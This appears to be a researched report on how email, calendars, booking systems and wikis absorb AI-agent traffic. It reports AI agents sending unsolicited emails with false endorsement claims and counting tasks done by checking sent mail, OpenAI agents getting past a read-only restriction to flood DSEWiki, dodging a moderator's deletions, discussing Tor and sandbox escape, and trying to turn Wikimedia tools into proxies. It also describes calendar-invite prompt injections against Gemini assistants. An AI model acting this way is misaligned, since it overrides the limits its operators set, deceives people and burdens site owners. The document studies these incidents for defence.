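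Google also asks senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1 per cent and never to let it reach 0.3 per cent. If 5,000 messages all reach inboxes, 15 complaints would hit that upper limit. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, mail that fails authentication may bounce or go to the spam folder, while a bulk sender with too many complaints finds it harder to reach inboxes. Google has enforced the authentication rules more strictly since November 2025. A bulk sender above 0.3 per cent also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until it has stayed below that level for seven days in a row.

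Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for Outlook.com on 5 May 2025, also for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day. By then the four largest consumer mail providers all required authentication, according to Spam Resource's *Microsoft Joins the Club* (2025). Businesses comply because they need to reach the many customers who use these providers. A wiki with a dozen active members lacks this leverage over the people who write to it.

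### When the sender means well

The non-profit Sage runs the AI Village, an experiment that gives a group of AI agents their own computers and email accounts and lets them pursue a goal in public. On 22 December 2025 the organisers told ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the organisers' page about that week, reports that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. An AI model wrote the page's summary, which carries a warning about possible errors, but other evidence supports its account of the main events.

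Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed one case from the experiment's public logs. On Christmas Day an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found an email address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, and sent him six paragraphs of thanks. The organisers had asked for appreciation, but the agent recorded the act as complete after checking that its "Sent" folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. Pike responded furiously in public. Two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, wrote back to ask the agents to stop.

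AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published that November, had already described how agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Most of the emails contained false statements. After one charity politely declined to use a tool the agents had built, the agents told other charities that it had endorsed the tool. Adam Binksmith, one of AI Village's organisers, told Willison after the Christmas emails that the organisers should probably have acted sooner, though he thought the emails had wasted very little of people's time.

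Email's defences were not designed for a message like the one to Pike. It came from the experiment's own domain and said that an AI system had written it, so authentication could only have confirmed what Pike could already read. The experiment's few hundred emails in a week were far below the bulk-sender threshold of 5,000 a day. The text was polite and specific to him, and a filter strict enough to stop it would also stop letters from human admirers.

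Requiring a computation for each email would not have helped either. The agent sent its Christmas emails about 15 minutes apart, so a 43-second puzzle would have made little difference. In mid-2026 the Village had more than 15 agents running 20 hours a week and cost about $10,000 a month, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. That is a little under $8 per agent per hour, or roughly $2 for an email that takes 15 minutes. Spammers in 2008 charged less than a hundredth of a cent per email. An agent that did not have to use Gmail's web page would be much cheaper, but the organisers were not trying to make money from the emails, so an added cost could not have made them unprofitable.

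Other lessons from email carry over better. Google lets recipients decide what counts as spam, whatever the sender intended, and the same standard would have exposed the kindness campaign within days. An easy way to refuse messages also matters, but only if the refusal reaches every agent the operator runs. Abramov had to ask the agent that wrote to him to pass his complaint to the others. Google also holds companies that send email for clients responsible for what those clients send, and companies that supply personal agents are in a similar position.

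On 26 December the organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. By mid-2026, to email a stranger, an agent had to submit the recipient and the text to a person, who approved the email only if it offered the recipient substantial value. Binksmith explains that agents had often overestimated that value or ignored it. Having the operator screen emails is fairer than leaving that work to recipients, but somebody has to read every draft. The arrangement also depends on the agents following their instructions, because, as Willison pointed out, an agent with a web browser could open another email account.

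Almost nobody wants spam, so it is easy to condemn, and email's defences against it could be crude. But many agents will write on behalf of a real person to somebody who may be glad to hear from them. Suppose 200 people are looking for a flat in a town with 100 landlords, and each person's agent writes to 40 of them. Every landlord receives 80 enquiries on average, all of them honest and each from a different sender who has written only 40 emails. A landlord with one flat to let would have welcomed the first ten and has no reason to report the rest as spam, but still has to read them.

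## What happens to shared calendars and booking systems?

A stranger's invitation may appear among the day's appointments before the calendar's owner has agreed to it, whereas the landlord with 80 enquiries can leave some of them unread. Declining the invitation frees the hour, so the damage is easier to undo than in a booking system for driving tests or restaurant tables.

### Invitations from strangers

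Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes three settings for incoming invitations. With "From everyone", an invitation to a person's address goes onto their calendar automatically. With "Only if the sender is known", this happens only if the sender is in the person's contacts, belongs to the same organisation or has dealt with them before. Anyone else's invitation arrives as an email. The third setting puts nothing on the calendar until the person responds to the email.

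Google Calendar has long added invitations "From everyone" by default, which helps people who meet strangers for work. When a new client proposes Thursday at two, a consultant can immediately see any conflict. Advertisers can also use invitations to put their text on people's calendars, and the calendar may even send a reminder. In late 2016, a wave of these advertisements reached users of Apple's iCloud calendar. Users who declined an invitation revealed to the sender that somebody was reading that address, so Apple added a way to report junk invitations without answering them. Google acknowledged a wave of calendar spam in 2019 and introduced a setting for "known" senders in 2022, but users had to turn it on themselves.

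In March 2026, Brown University changed the default calendar setting for everybody so that a stranger's invitation has to arrive as an email, where filters can examine it. Grossi (2026), in *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*, explains that fake events were reaching calendars without passing through the university's defences against phishing, the practice of tricking people into giving away passwords. Often no email came with these events, so they bypassed filters that had improved for thirty years. Their descriptions contained links to pages that stole passwords or installed malicious software.

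Grossi expected the change to affect mainly people who manage somebody else's calendar and people who often meet outsiders. An assistant who opens a professor's calendar no longer sees a stranger's invitation there, because it is waiting in the professor's inbox. Brown University's *How to Prevent Spam Events on Your Google Calendar* describes a checkbox that lets people with access to the calendar see pending invitations even when its owner does not. For staff who need to see every invitation at once, Grossi suggests an email filter that labels and stars the ones from outside the university. Anyone can also return to the old setting and accept the risk.

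These burdens are small but fall unevenly. Someone who arranges twenty outside visits a month has to set up the filter, watch it and approve twenty invitations, while a colleague who never deals with strangers may not notice any change. The "known" setting also affects privacy because, as Google warns, it might reveal to senders that they are not in the recipient's contacts. Grossi gives no count of fake events before the change, and it is hard to say how many genuine invitations people have missed since. Brown's experience is good evidence of why an institution gives up default trust, but these gaps make it weaker evidence of what the institution gains.

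The "known" setting is a mostly automatic allowlist, since a single exchange with someone adds them to it. A throwaway account gets no access until somebody responds to it. But the setting checks only the account, not who or what is using it. If 30 colleagues each ask an agent to find half an hour with the same dean, and the agents send invitations from the colleagues' own accounts, all 30 go straight onto the dean's calendar. No one has broken a rule, but the dean's assistant has to sort out the clashes.

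### When an assistant reads the calendar

A fake calendar event used to do little harm unless a person read it, believed it and clicked a link. An AI assistant with access to the calendar removes most of those steps. When the user asks what is on today, the assistant reads the event titles to answer. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested what a stranger could do by exploiting this in assistants built on Google's Gemini models.

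A language model receives its user's request and the calendar entries as one stretch of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from information. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In many of the experiments, the researchers sent an invitation with instructions in its title, then played the victim and asked the assistant about upcoming events. They demonstrated 14 attacks, all on their own accounts, and some used emails or shared documents instead of invitations. In one, the assistant deleted an unrelated event. In others, it turned on a boiler, opened the windows of an apartment, gave away the user's location, or started a video call that showed the user to the attacker. Some of the attacks also got past restrictions that Google had placed on the assistant.

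The assistant could do all this because its user had given it permission. A stranger who can add an event to someone's calendar normally has no other power over that person. But if an assistant follows instructions in the event's text, the stranger can also use the assistant's permissions, including those for email and the house. The risk of an open calendar therefore grows as users give their assistants more permissions to make them more useful.

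To rate the risks, Nassi and colleagues adapted a method that the car industry uses for security threats. It combines the harm an attack would do with how practical the attack is. The practicality score is the average of six factors, each rated from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker.

| Factor | What most of the attacks needed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | 3 |
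| Expertise | About a computing degree | 2 |
| Opportunity | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| Victim's part | A common request, such as asking about meetings | 2 |

The average is 2.5, and scores of 2.4 or higher count as "very likely". That label is a little misleading, because the score measures how easy an attack is, not how many people will try it. The average is also close to the threshold, so an attack that worked only when the victim made an unusual request would score 2.3 and drop to "likely".

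The method rates each attack by the worst of its financial, operational, privacy and safety harms. Deleting a random event is a minor harm, so it is a medium risk. Opening someone's windows rates as critical because outsiders could photograph the occupants. Nassi and colleagues rated 73 per cent of the threats high to critical. That share includes turning on a boiler as well as filming the victim, because any very likely attack with at least moderate harm counts as high risk. The percentage depends heavily on the method's thresholds. The demonstrations are stronger evidence because they worked on products that people were using.

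The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. By late June Google had introduced several defences. The assistant asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, treats links more strictly and uses a separate classifier to detect injected instructions. Google thanked the researchers in a statement but described the techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. Nassi and colleagues estimated that defences could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

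Asking the user to confirm before the assistant operates windows or boilers is a sensible protection, though it adds a question each time. It does less against attacks that only change what the assistant tells its user. In two of the demonstrations, the assistant read out abuse and recommended an investment, so there was no action to confirm.

Brown's new default would have kept a stranger's invitation off the calendar, and Nassi and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks depended partly on this setting. They point out that it doesn't block invitations from a spouse, boss or former friend whom the system already counts as known. It also protects people from fake events better than it protects an assistant that reads their email, because the stranger's text still reaches the inbox, where the assistant can find the same instructions.

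### Britain's driving tests

Learner drivers in Great Britain book their practical test on the website of the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which lists slots up to 24 weeks ahead. Until May 2026, instructors and driving schools could book on a learner's behalf. The average wait rose from just over five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025, according to *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. A weekday test costs £62, but some learners paid resellers up to £500. In a DVSA survey, about 31 per cent of respondents had used a third party to book.

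A reseller who books a test at a busy centre can be fairly sure that someone will want it, and may gain more than £400, so it is worth running a program that checks the website all day. By comparison, the spammers who ran the Storm botnet needed 12 million messages to make one sale. The booking programs were mostly ordinary bots with one fixed task, so the case is evidence about automated booking in general and only indirectly about AI agents.

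Resellers could also exploit the website's trust in its users. Instructors had good reasons to swap pupils between tests, for example when one was not ready. In 2024, instructors, schools and other businesses made 327,000 swaps, about one for every six tests. The same feature lets a reseller book a test in one learner's name, then find a buyer and swap them in. The National Audit Office found that some learners' licence details had appeared in far more bookings and swaps than normal use could explain. Between January and September 2025, DVSA closed 880 business accounts for breaking its terms, leaving 11,600 active.

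Bots did not cause most of the shortage of driving tests. When a reseller sells every slot, the same number of people take a test each week, but someone who can pay £500 goes ahead of someone who can't. Bots waste tests only when the slots they hold go unused. Of the 1.96 million tests that DVSA provided in 2024-25, about 130,000 did not take place for reasons outside its control. Even if unsold slots explained all of these, which is very unlikely, the loss would be about three and a half weeks of testing.

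The pandemic did more damage. In September 2025 DVSA estimated that 400,000 of the bookings in its system were left over from tests it could not provide during the pandemic. That is more than ten weeks of work at the 2024-25 rate. DVSA expected another 360,000 people from the same backlog to book later. New demand also grew much faster than the number of examiners.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
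| Theory test passes per year | 2019-20 | 43% higher in 2024-25 |
| Provisional licence applications by people from the ten countries with the most applicants | 98,000 in 2018 | 339,000 in 2024 |
| Full-time equivalent examiners | 1,461 in February 2021 | 1,544 in September 2025 |
| Share of slots still open to book | 15% in September 2024 | 5% in September 2025 |
| Traffic on the booking website | September 2024 | Five times as high in September 2025 |

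DVSA ran 19 recruitment campaigns in that period, and only one of those it completed filled at least half its posts. About 14 per cent of examiners left in 2024-25. Each examiner accounts for roughly 1,270 tests a year, so the 400 extra examiners the agency wants would add about half a million tests a year, far more than even a perfect defence against bots could free.

Bots still did harm by putting so much load on the 18-year-old website that it became unstable and hard to use. DVSA's protective software worked at first, but then traffic rose five-fold in a year. The scarcity that attracted resellers also led some honest learners to book before they were ready, or at a centre where they did not intend to take the test, and plan to change the booking later. This was sensible for each learner, since waiting until they were ready to book could have meant waiting another five months, but it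 made slots scarcer and reselling more profitable.

The official waiting time cannot separate these effects, because it is based on the first week in which at least 10 per cent of slots are still open, not on an average of how long people waited. Suppose a centre offers 100 tests a week and learners have filled the next ten weeks, so the reported wait is 11 weeks. If resellers take 95 slots in each of the ten weeks after that, the reported wait rises to 21 weeks, although the centre will still test the same number of people each week. The measure is also capped at 24 weeks, because the website lists nothing later, and 70 per cent of centres had reached that limit by September 2025. This may be why the reported average rose only from 21 to 22 weeks between December 2024 and September 2025, while bot traffic was growing quickly.

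DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026) sets out three new booking rules. On 31 March 2026 DVSA cut the number of times a learner could change a booking from six to two. From 12 May it was illegal for anyone but the learner to make the booking. From 9 June learners could move a test only to one of the three nearest centres. The limits on changes are useful even if some resellers ignore the law, because a slot is worth less if they cannot easily move it to another person or town.

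The new terms of use also forbid bots and automated searching of any kind. The ban covers a learner's own agent looking for an earlier date as well as a reseller's, because of the volume of requests agents could send. The National Audit Office reports that about 680,000 people held a valid theory certificate but had no booking. If one in ten of them had an agent check for cancellations every five minutes, the website would receive more than 800,000 requests an hour, all on behalf of people entitled to take a test.

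DVSA's *New driving test booking rules*, a notice to instructors, describes enforcement since then. The agency had suspended online booking for 1,178 licence numbers after its monitoring picked up unusual activity, and had suspended seven business accounts that were still trying to book tests with bots. It had also asked Apple and Google to remove booking apps. Learners with a suspended licence number can still book by telephone, which matters because some may have given their details to an app without realising what it would do. The counts show that DVSA is acting but not how much reselling continues, since a low number could mean that few people are trying or that the monitoring misses most of them.

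Shorter waits would not prove that the rule worked, because the supply of tests is also growing. In the year to March 2026, before the rule began, DVSA carried out 1,998,608 tests, 8.6 per cent more than the year before. Military examiners have since started to help. The agency had 1,604 examiners in April 2026, 60 more than in September, which is a gain of fewer than nine a month. Its plan to cut waits to seven weeks by November 2027 called for 18 a month. It would be better evidence of success if a smaller share of learners paid third parties while waits were still long.

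The rule makes booking less convenient for learners. Instructors can still block out times when they are unavailable, but they can no longer time bookings to their pupils' progress. Some of the banned services only looked for cancellations, and these were useful when they filled a slot that would otherwise have stayed empty. Learners who work during the day now have to find such a slot themselves by visiting the website at the right moment.

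### Restaurant tables

Restaurants had trouble with bots long before AI agents. In The Star's *Restaurant owners are fed up with reservation-hoarding bots* (2023), the booking platform Resy said it closed suspicious accounts, cancelled their reservations and blocked bot traffic. Its rival Tock made users tick boxes to confirm that they were people. Double Chicken Please, a New York bar, took reservations for fewer seats and welcomed more walk-ins. A bot cannot make the effort of turning up in person, so the bar had restored one of the conditions that once protected the wiki.

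Lawmakers were then mainly targeting resale. In 2024 New York became the first US state to require websites to have a written agreement with a restaurant before listing its reservations, according to the National Restaurant Association (2025). At least six other states have considered similar laws. A personal agent differs because it books a table for the person who will eat there and has nothing to list. Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, asks whether New York's law restricts such services at all.

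Resy did not need a law to ban an entrepreneur whose agent had been looking for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib in Manhattan. The ban came in August 2026, shortly before Meta launched Muse. Jackson reports that the agent had checked "hundreds of times every hour of the day". At 200 checks an hour, it would have made 4,800 a day for one dinner. A very keen person might check ten times a day, so this one customer's agent would have made as many checks as 480 such people. The customer wanted to use the table himself and presumably had not thought of this as an attack.

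The checking helps a diner only while others aren't doing it too. Suppose 100 people want 20 tables that may become available at any moment. If ten of them have agents that react within seconds, those ten will probably all get a table, leaving the other 90 with about an 11 per cent chance of getting one of the remaining ten. Once all 100 have equally fast agents, everyone's chance is 20 per cent, the same as before anybody had one. But if each agent checks 200 times an hour, the booking service has to answer 20,000 requests an hour to fill the same 20 tables.

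A lottery would remove the reward for speed. The restaurant could accept requests all morning and draw 20 at random at noon, and nobody would need to check for openings. However, people could enter under several names. If the ten people with agents each enter under five names, there are 140 entries for 20 tables. The 90 honest entrants then have a 14 per cent chance each, while each of the ten has about a 54 per cent chance of getting at least one table. A driving test avoids this problem because the person taking it must hold the licence in the booking, but few restaurants would want to inspect identity documents at the door.

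Evidence of what agents did to restaurants in the autumn of 2026 is mostly anecdotal. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) describes trying to reserve a table at Julius' Castle in San Francisco the moment bookings opened. Within about 90 seconds, a month of reservations was gone. Barmann doubted that people alone could have done this, but the restaurant was popular and released its tables at a known time, so a crowd of people might have managed it. The platform could settle the matter by checking its records for how many accounts made bookings and how quickly each moved through the page.

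Barmann also cites restaurant owners quoted in Grub Street, a New York food publication. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the Golden Steer, said that bookings made by AI were the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to mistakes, such as a table for five for a party of two. If true, this is worrying, because empty chairs cost a restaurant money even when the customer turns up. The claim is testable but comes without figures, and staff may recognise an AI booking only when something goes wrong with it, which would make AI bookings seem worse than they are. Another owner described emails containing an invented story about a dying relative, meant to get a booking changed. None of these accounts is specifically about Muse, so they can't show what its launch added.

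A more controlled example comes from The RealReal, a website that sells second-hand luxury goods and reserves an item for 20 minutes while a customer decides. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) recounts an experiment by the technology publication The Verge, in which Muse renewed its reservations on ten items for hours without buying any. Each item was one of a kind, so nobody else could buy it in the meantime. Few people would have the patience for the 30 renewals an hour this takes, and that tedium was the main reason the 20-minute limit had protected other shoppers. The website could prevent this by allowing each customer one renewal per item, provided it could recognise the customer. Because journalists set up the test, it shows that the problem can occur but not how often real users cause it.

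Restaurants can fall back on taking bookings by telephone, since a call takes time and a person can make only one at once, but that protection is weakening too. In *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*, Constantin (2026) reports that the startup Instinct, whose agent rings restaurants on its own phone line, raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion. If 40 such calls arrive on a Friday afternoon and each lasts three minutes, somebody spends two hours answering them. Unlike extra requests to a website, these calls take up the time of a person who may also be greeting guests.

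Constantin notes that since 2 August 2026, European Union rules have required such systems to disclose that they are not human. A restaurant that hears this at the start of a call can direct the agent to its website, which saves most of the three minutes. The restaurant still has to answer the phone, and one outside the EU may not get the warning.

Resy, meanwhile, has given agents it approves of a way to connect to its service. Its website describes connections to AI platforms such as Anthropic's Claude, which the company hopes will bring restaurants more diners. Claude users can check current availability and book tables across the United States, according to *Resy*, Anthropic's listing for the connection. Restaurants with empty tables have good reason to welcome this, because agents that suggest them can bring in new customers.

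The approved route is effectively an allowlist of platforms. Because Resy controls the connection that requests come through, it can limit a whole platform's traffic and has a company to complain to when something goes wrong. It can also tell an agent when to expect new tables, or notify it of a cancellation, so the agent doesn't have to check 200 times an hour. That would solve the load problem, but tables at 4 Charles Prime Rib would still be scarce, and Resy would still have to decide whether a cancellation goes to the fastest agent, the person who has waited longest, or a diner who has no agent.

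## What happened when agents began writing to public wikis?

Wikipedia had an approved route for automated visitors long before Resy did. Anyone who wants to run a bot on the English Wikipedia has to give it its own account, disclose that the account is automated, and describe its task on a public page. Volunteers who specialise in these requests ask questions and usually allow a short trial. If they approve the bot, its account gets a flag that lets editors hide its routine edits from the list of recent changes and focus on everyone else's. The operator remains responsible for what the bot does, and an administrator can block it if it goes wrong.

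Requiring approval for bots is a deliberate exception to default trust. People can edit without approval and answer any questions afterward, but a bot's operator has to answer them beforehand. A person who misunderstands a rule might spoil five pages before another editor steps in, but a bot that misapplies the same rule can spoil thousands. Approval works best for a program with one fixed task, such as repairing dead links, because its trial edits closely resemble its later ones. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so a good trial is weaker evidence of what it will do later.

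### When the anti-vandalism bot went down

Some approved bots check people's edits. One of them, ClueBot NG, scores new edits by how much they resemble known vandalism and reverses the most suspicious ones, often within seconds. In the first half of 2011 it went down four times, for days or weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, treated these outages as a natural experiment and compared how Wikipedia dealt with bad edits with and without the bot running.

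Editors took almost twice as long to reverse an edit while the bot was down. At first they reversed a smaller share of the edits made during an outage, but they eventually caught up. Geiger and Halfaker attribute this to Wikipedia's layers of defence, which act at different speeds. Bots remove obvious vandalism first, people with patrolling software find more, and ordinary editors notice some of the rest when they happen to read the page. Without the bot, people had to remove the obvious vandalism too, and they were slower at it.

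On a page with steady traffic, a false sentence that stays up twice as long misleads twice as many readers. The comparison between periods with and without the bot is fairly convincing, because the site and its rules stayed the same. But it covers only edits that somebody eventually recognised as bad. A fluent paragraph with a wrong date could stay up whether or not the bot was running.

Wikipedia's editors could catch up because there were so many of them. In 2026, agents flooded a wiki that had hardly any.

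### Six weeks on DSEWiki

DSEWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers. It is about 25 years old and hosted in Graz, Austria, according to Cornelißen's *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (2026). People had edited it only 20 times in the previous decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 4 September 2026) reported that AI agents had been using it to leave messages for one another.

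The agents were working through timed exercises that involved web research, usually in five rounds. One agent believed it had almost 16 minutes for the first question, but later questions had limits as short as 65 seconds. Answers that other agents had already found were therefore very useful, and agents could leave them on the wiki. OpenAI had meant these agents to read the web without writing to it, but they got past that restriction.

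The sequence below combines the researchers' timeline with the one in Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make their first known test edits, on other wikis |
| 24 May | Agents make their first successful edits to DSEWiki, mostly lists of links |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and clears them away |
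| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | An agent notices that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order and creates a backup page whose name starts with ZZZ |
| 21 June | Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appear |
| 22 June | The agents stop |
| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits, on a different topic |

The two timelines differ on where the tests of 11 May took place. Von Arx and colleagues name PublicTestWiki, a site for trying out wiki software, while Willison names the practice page of UseModWiki, an old wiki program. The agents may have tried both.

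News reports also give different totals, mainly because they count different things. Von Arx and colleagues found about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined. Roughly 17,000 were on DSEWiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), and the rest were on sites such as PublicTestWiki and Uncyclopedia. The Reuters story that broke the news, Seetharaman and Satter's *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, gives "more than 15,000" edits for DSEWiki alone, which is consistent with 17,000. Cornelißen's lower figure of 13,400 is close to the count for the busiest week.

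Any of these totals is far larger than the wiki's normal traffic. DSEWiki had been receiving about one edit every six months. In the busiest week it received about 13,000, or about one every 47 seconds.

The agents posted under more than 3,700 names they chose themselves, averaging fewer than five posts per name. The number of agents could differ from the number of names, because one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. About half the names suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anybody could have typed those names, but SiliconANGLE reports that about 98.5 per cent of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud computing service, Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

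### Which conditions had failed

**Hardly anyone was watching the wiki.** The posts were easy to recognise, but the moderator didn't clean them up until nine days after the first successful edits. One page on DSEWiki, a German programming wiki, was called "DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5". On an active wiki, a regular would probably have spotted it in the list of recent changes the same day. DSEWiki still had its moderator, but no community of regulars who read that list out of interest.

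Web software normally distinguishes requests to view a page from requests to submit something, and only the second kind should change content. Willison found that DSEWiki's software, which appears to be related to UseModWiki, did not reliably separate the two, so a request to view a page could also save an edit. People would hardly have noticed, because they used the edit form anyway. But a program with permission only to read pages could, in effect, also edit them. Replacing the software would have been a lot of work for a site with two edits a year, so it is understandable that nobody had done it.

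The moderator also faced far more edits than one person could review. At one minute each, 13,000 edits would take 217 hours to check, and a week has 168. By 19 June the moderator was evidently deleting whole pages, which is much quicker because one page can contain many edits. But a program can copy a page at least as quickly as a person can delete it.

Deletion also deterred agents less than it had deterred vandals on the early wiki. Vandals wanted people to see their work, so quick repairs discouraged them. The agents' posts had to last only until another agent read them, so deleting an answer after others had used it made no difference to them. Agents edited the wiki on 26 of the 30 days up to 22 June, even though the moderator had deleted their posts on 2 June.

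Blocking individual names would have achieved little, since the agents could choose new ones. Blocking all of Azure would have worked better, at least at first, and inconvenienced almost nobody on such a quiet wiki. But the 1.5 per cent of edits that came from elsewhere would still have got through, and these numbered about 255, nearly 13 times the previous decade's total. The agents might also have switched to other addresses, as some of their messages discussed Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from.

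For years, DSEWiki had probably been left alone mostly because few people visited it, which gave advertisers little reason to post there. The agents did not need human readers, only somewhere to store text. They used the wiki much as spammers in the 1990s used open mail relays, which let them reach people elsewhere while the relay's owner paid for the traffic. According to Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Agenten* (2026), Reuters described the agents' behaviour across many sites as not hacking and in some respects "closer to spam".

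Seetharaman and Satter report that the researchers also found efforts to tamper with the DSEWiki website itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a senior research fellow at King's College London, considered this an attempt at hacking, but OpenAI disagreed.

The direct damage was small, because a dormant wiki has few readers to mislead and the moderator could delete the pages. The case is therefore weak evidence about what agents would do to an active community, but much stronger evidence about abandoned open systems, of which the web has many. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki that agents edited nearly 30 times from May to July. So few edits would not trigger any sensible rate limit, and a teacher might never notice them.

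### What OpenAI said, and what the researchers could not see

Before the report came out, OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to findings it had not been allowed to read. Two people familiar with the matter said company officials had known about the wiki for weeks. Others said OpenAI's legal advisers were among those who had resisted a wider investigation. The company called claims that its legal team had discouraged such an investigation "false".

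On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" in a statement on X. It classed the incident as misalignment, meaning that an AI system had done something its developers did not intend. OpenAI said it had usually described misalignment in research publications, whereas it disclosed security breaches publicly. But this year, it wrote, "we've started to see misalignment cause new types of real-world impact". CTech quotes it as saying that its disclosure practices "need to expand". OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six reports under that framework, which OpenAI published on 17 September.

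OpenAI's distinction makes some sense inside the company, where staff may see agents that cheat on an exercise as a training problem. It makes less sense to a wiki moderator, for whom the clean-up takes just as long whichever department files the report, and who needs to know whom to contact while the posts are still arriving.

OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the posts, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when. European law requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Nolan found no equivalent requirement in US law. A report to a regulator might not help the affected site's owner unless somebody passed it on.

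The timing suggests that OpenAI stopped the agents itself. Visitors from its addresses first appeared on 21 June, and the edits stopped the next day. On 26 June, visitors from 33 of its addresses looked at the wiki. If so, OpenAI took about a day to stop edits that the moderator had been unable to stop in nearly three weeks, which is a good argument for making operators easy to reach. However, the evidence is circumstantial, and the agents briefly returned in July, so the stop was not complete.

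Von Arx and colleagues could see only what the agents had written in public. OpenAI has records of the agents' internal reasoning, which would reveal much more about why they acted as they did. Without those records, the researchers could not tell whether the exercises were part of training or testing. They reconstructed most of the deleted pages from DSEWiki's history, which had once let users repair damage to the wiki, but some short posts were lost for good because the history keeps only edits of more than 64 characters.

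It is also unclear how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that repeated training may have taught the model about DSEWiki, so that new agents already had this information when they started. If so, cleaning up the wiki could not have removed the information from the model. Only OpenAI could confirm this explanation.

Other people soon began looking for more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He and other volunteers traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Cornelißen counted more than 20 sites a few days after the first report, including RubyGems, a directory of software packages. Most of the volunteers' finds were a handful of posts,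 and many had no independent confirmation. Their search shows that an agent can help people monitor other agents as well as add to what people have to monitor, but this help came more than two months after the moderator needed it.

### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

These reports led the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, to check its own sites. It published its findings on 5 October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes them at length. The foundation believes OpenAI operated the agents it found. OpenAI did not respond when The Record, a cybersecurity news site, asked for comment.

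Almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, areas set aside for practice. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026), the article in The Record, describes them as edits "that were not published". The agents did save them, but not on pages that general readers would see. No one had requested the approval Wikipedia requires for bots.

A few edits were more worrying because they changed the settings of a citation tool. The foundation believes the agents may have meant to use the tool as a proxy, which would fetch data from other websites for them. Those websites would see the requests as coming from Wikimedia. If they blocked the source, they might also block a tool that Wikipedia's editors rely on.

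The foundation also hosts a public copy of Etherpad, a program for taking notes together. Some agents tried and failed to compromise it or use it as a proxy. Others used it to write notes about their tasks. The agents on DSEWiki had also begun by leaving useful material and only later addressed one another directly, but the foundation said the note-taking on Etherpad "did not appear to turn into coordination".

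The foundation found no evidence that agents had used its systems to coordinate, or that they had compromised its systems or data. It did not report damage to any article that the public reads. The most disruptive activity it found was a flood of automated read requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

Wikipedia's many editors and bots may be responsible for this better outcome, but the findings cannot show that, because the agents may never have tried to use the articles. Practice areas exist for people to make test edits, so an editor who saw an agent's edit there would have had little reason to object. Wikipedia's defences are mainly meant to catch damage to the encyclopedia, and an agent can misuse the site without causing any.

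The foundation has its own security staff, but it still expressed concern about the effort it took to find the activity and work out who was responsible. It began looking only after outsiders had published their discoveries. It asked AI companies to at least make their agents easy for non-profit site owners to identify, so that the owners can decide how to deal with them. Wikipedia's bot rules already ask for disclosure, but they work only if operators know about them and intend to follow them, and an operator who doesn't know that its agents are editing Wikipedia cannot apply for approval.

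### An agent whose operator was known

TomWikiAssist was a single AI agent whose operator knew it was editing Wikipedia. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, confirmed that he ran it. Wikipedia blocked the agent indefinitely for running unapproved bot scripts and editing at scale, according to an online summary of Gizmodo's *AI agent runs the I'm being censored playbook*.

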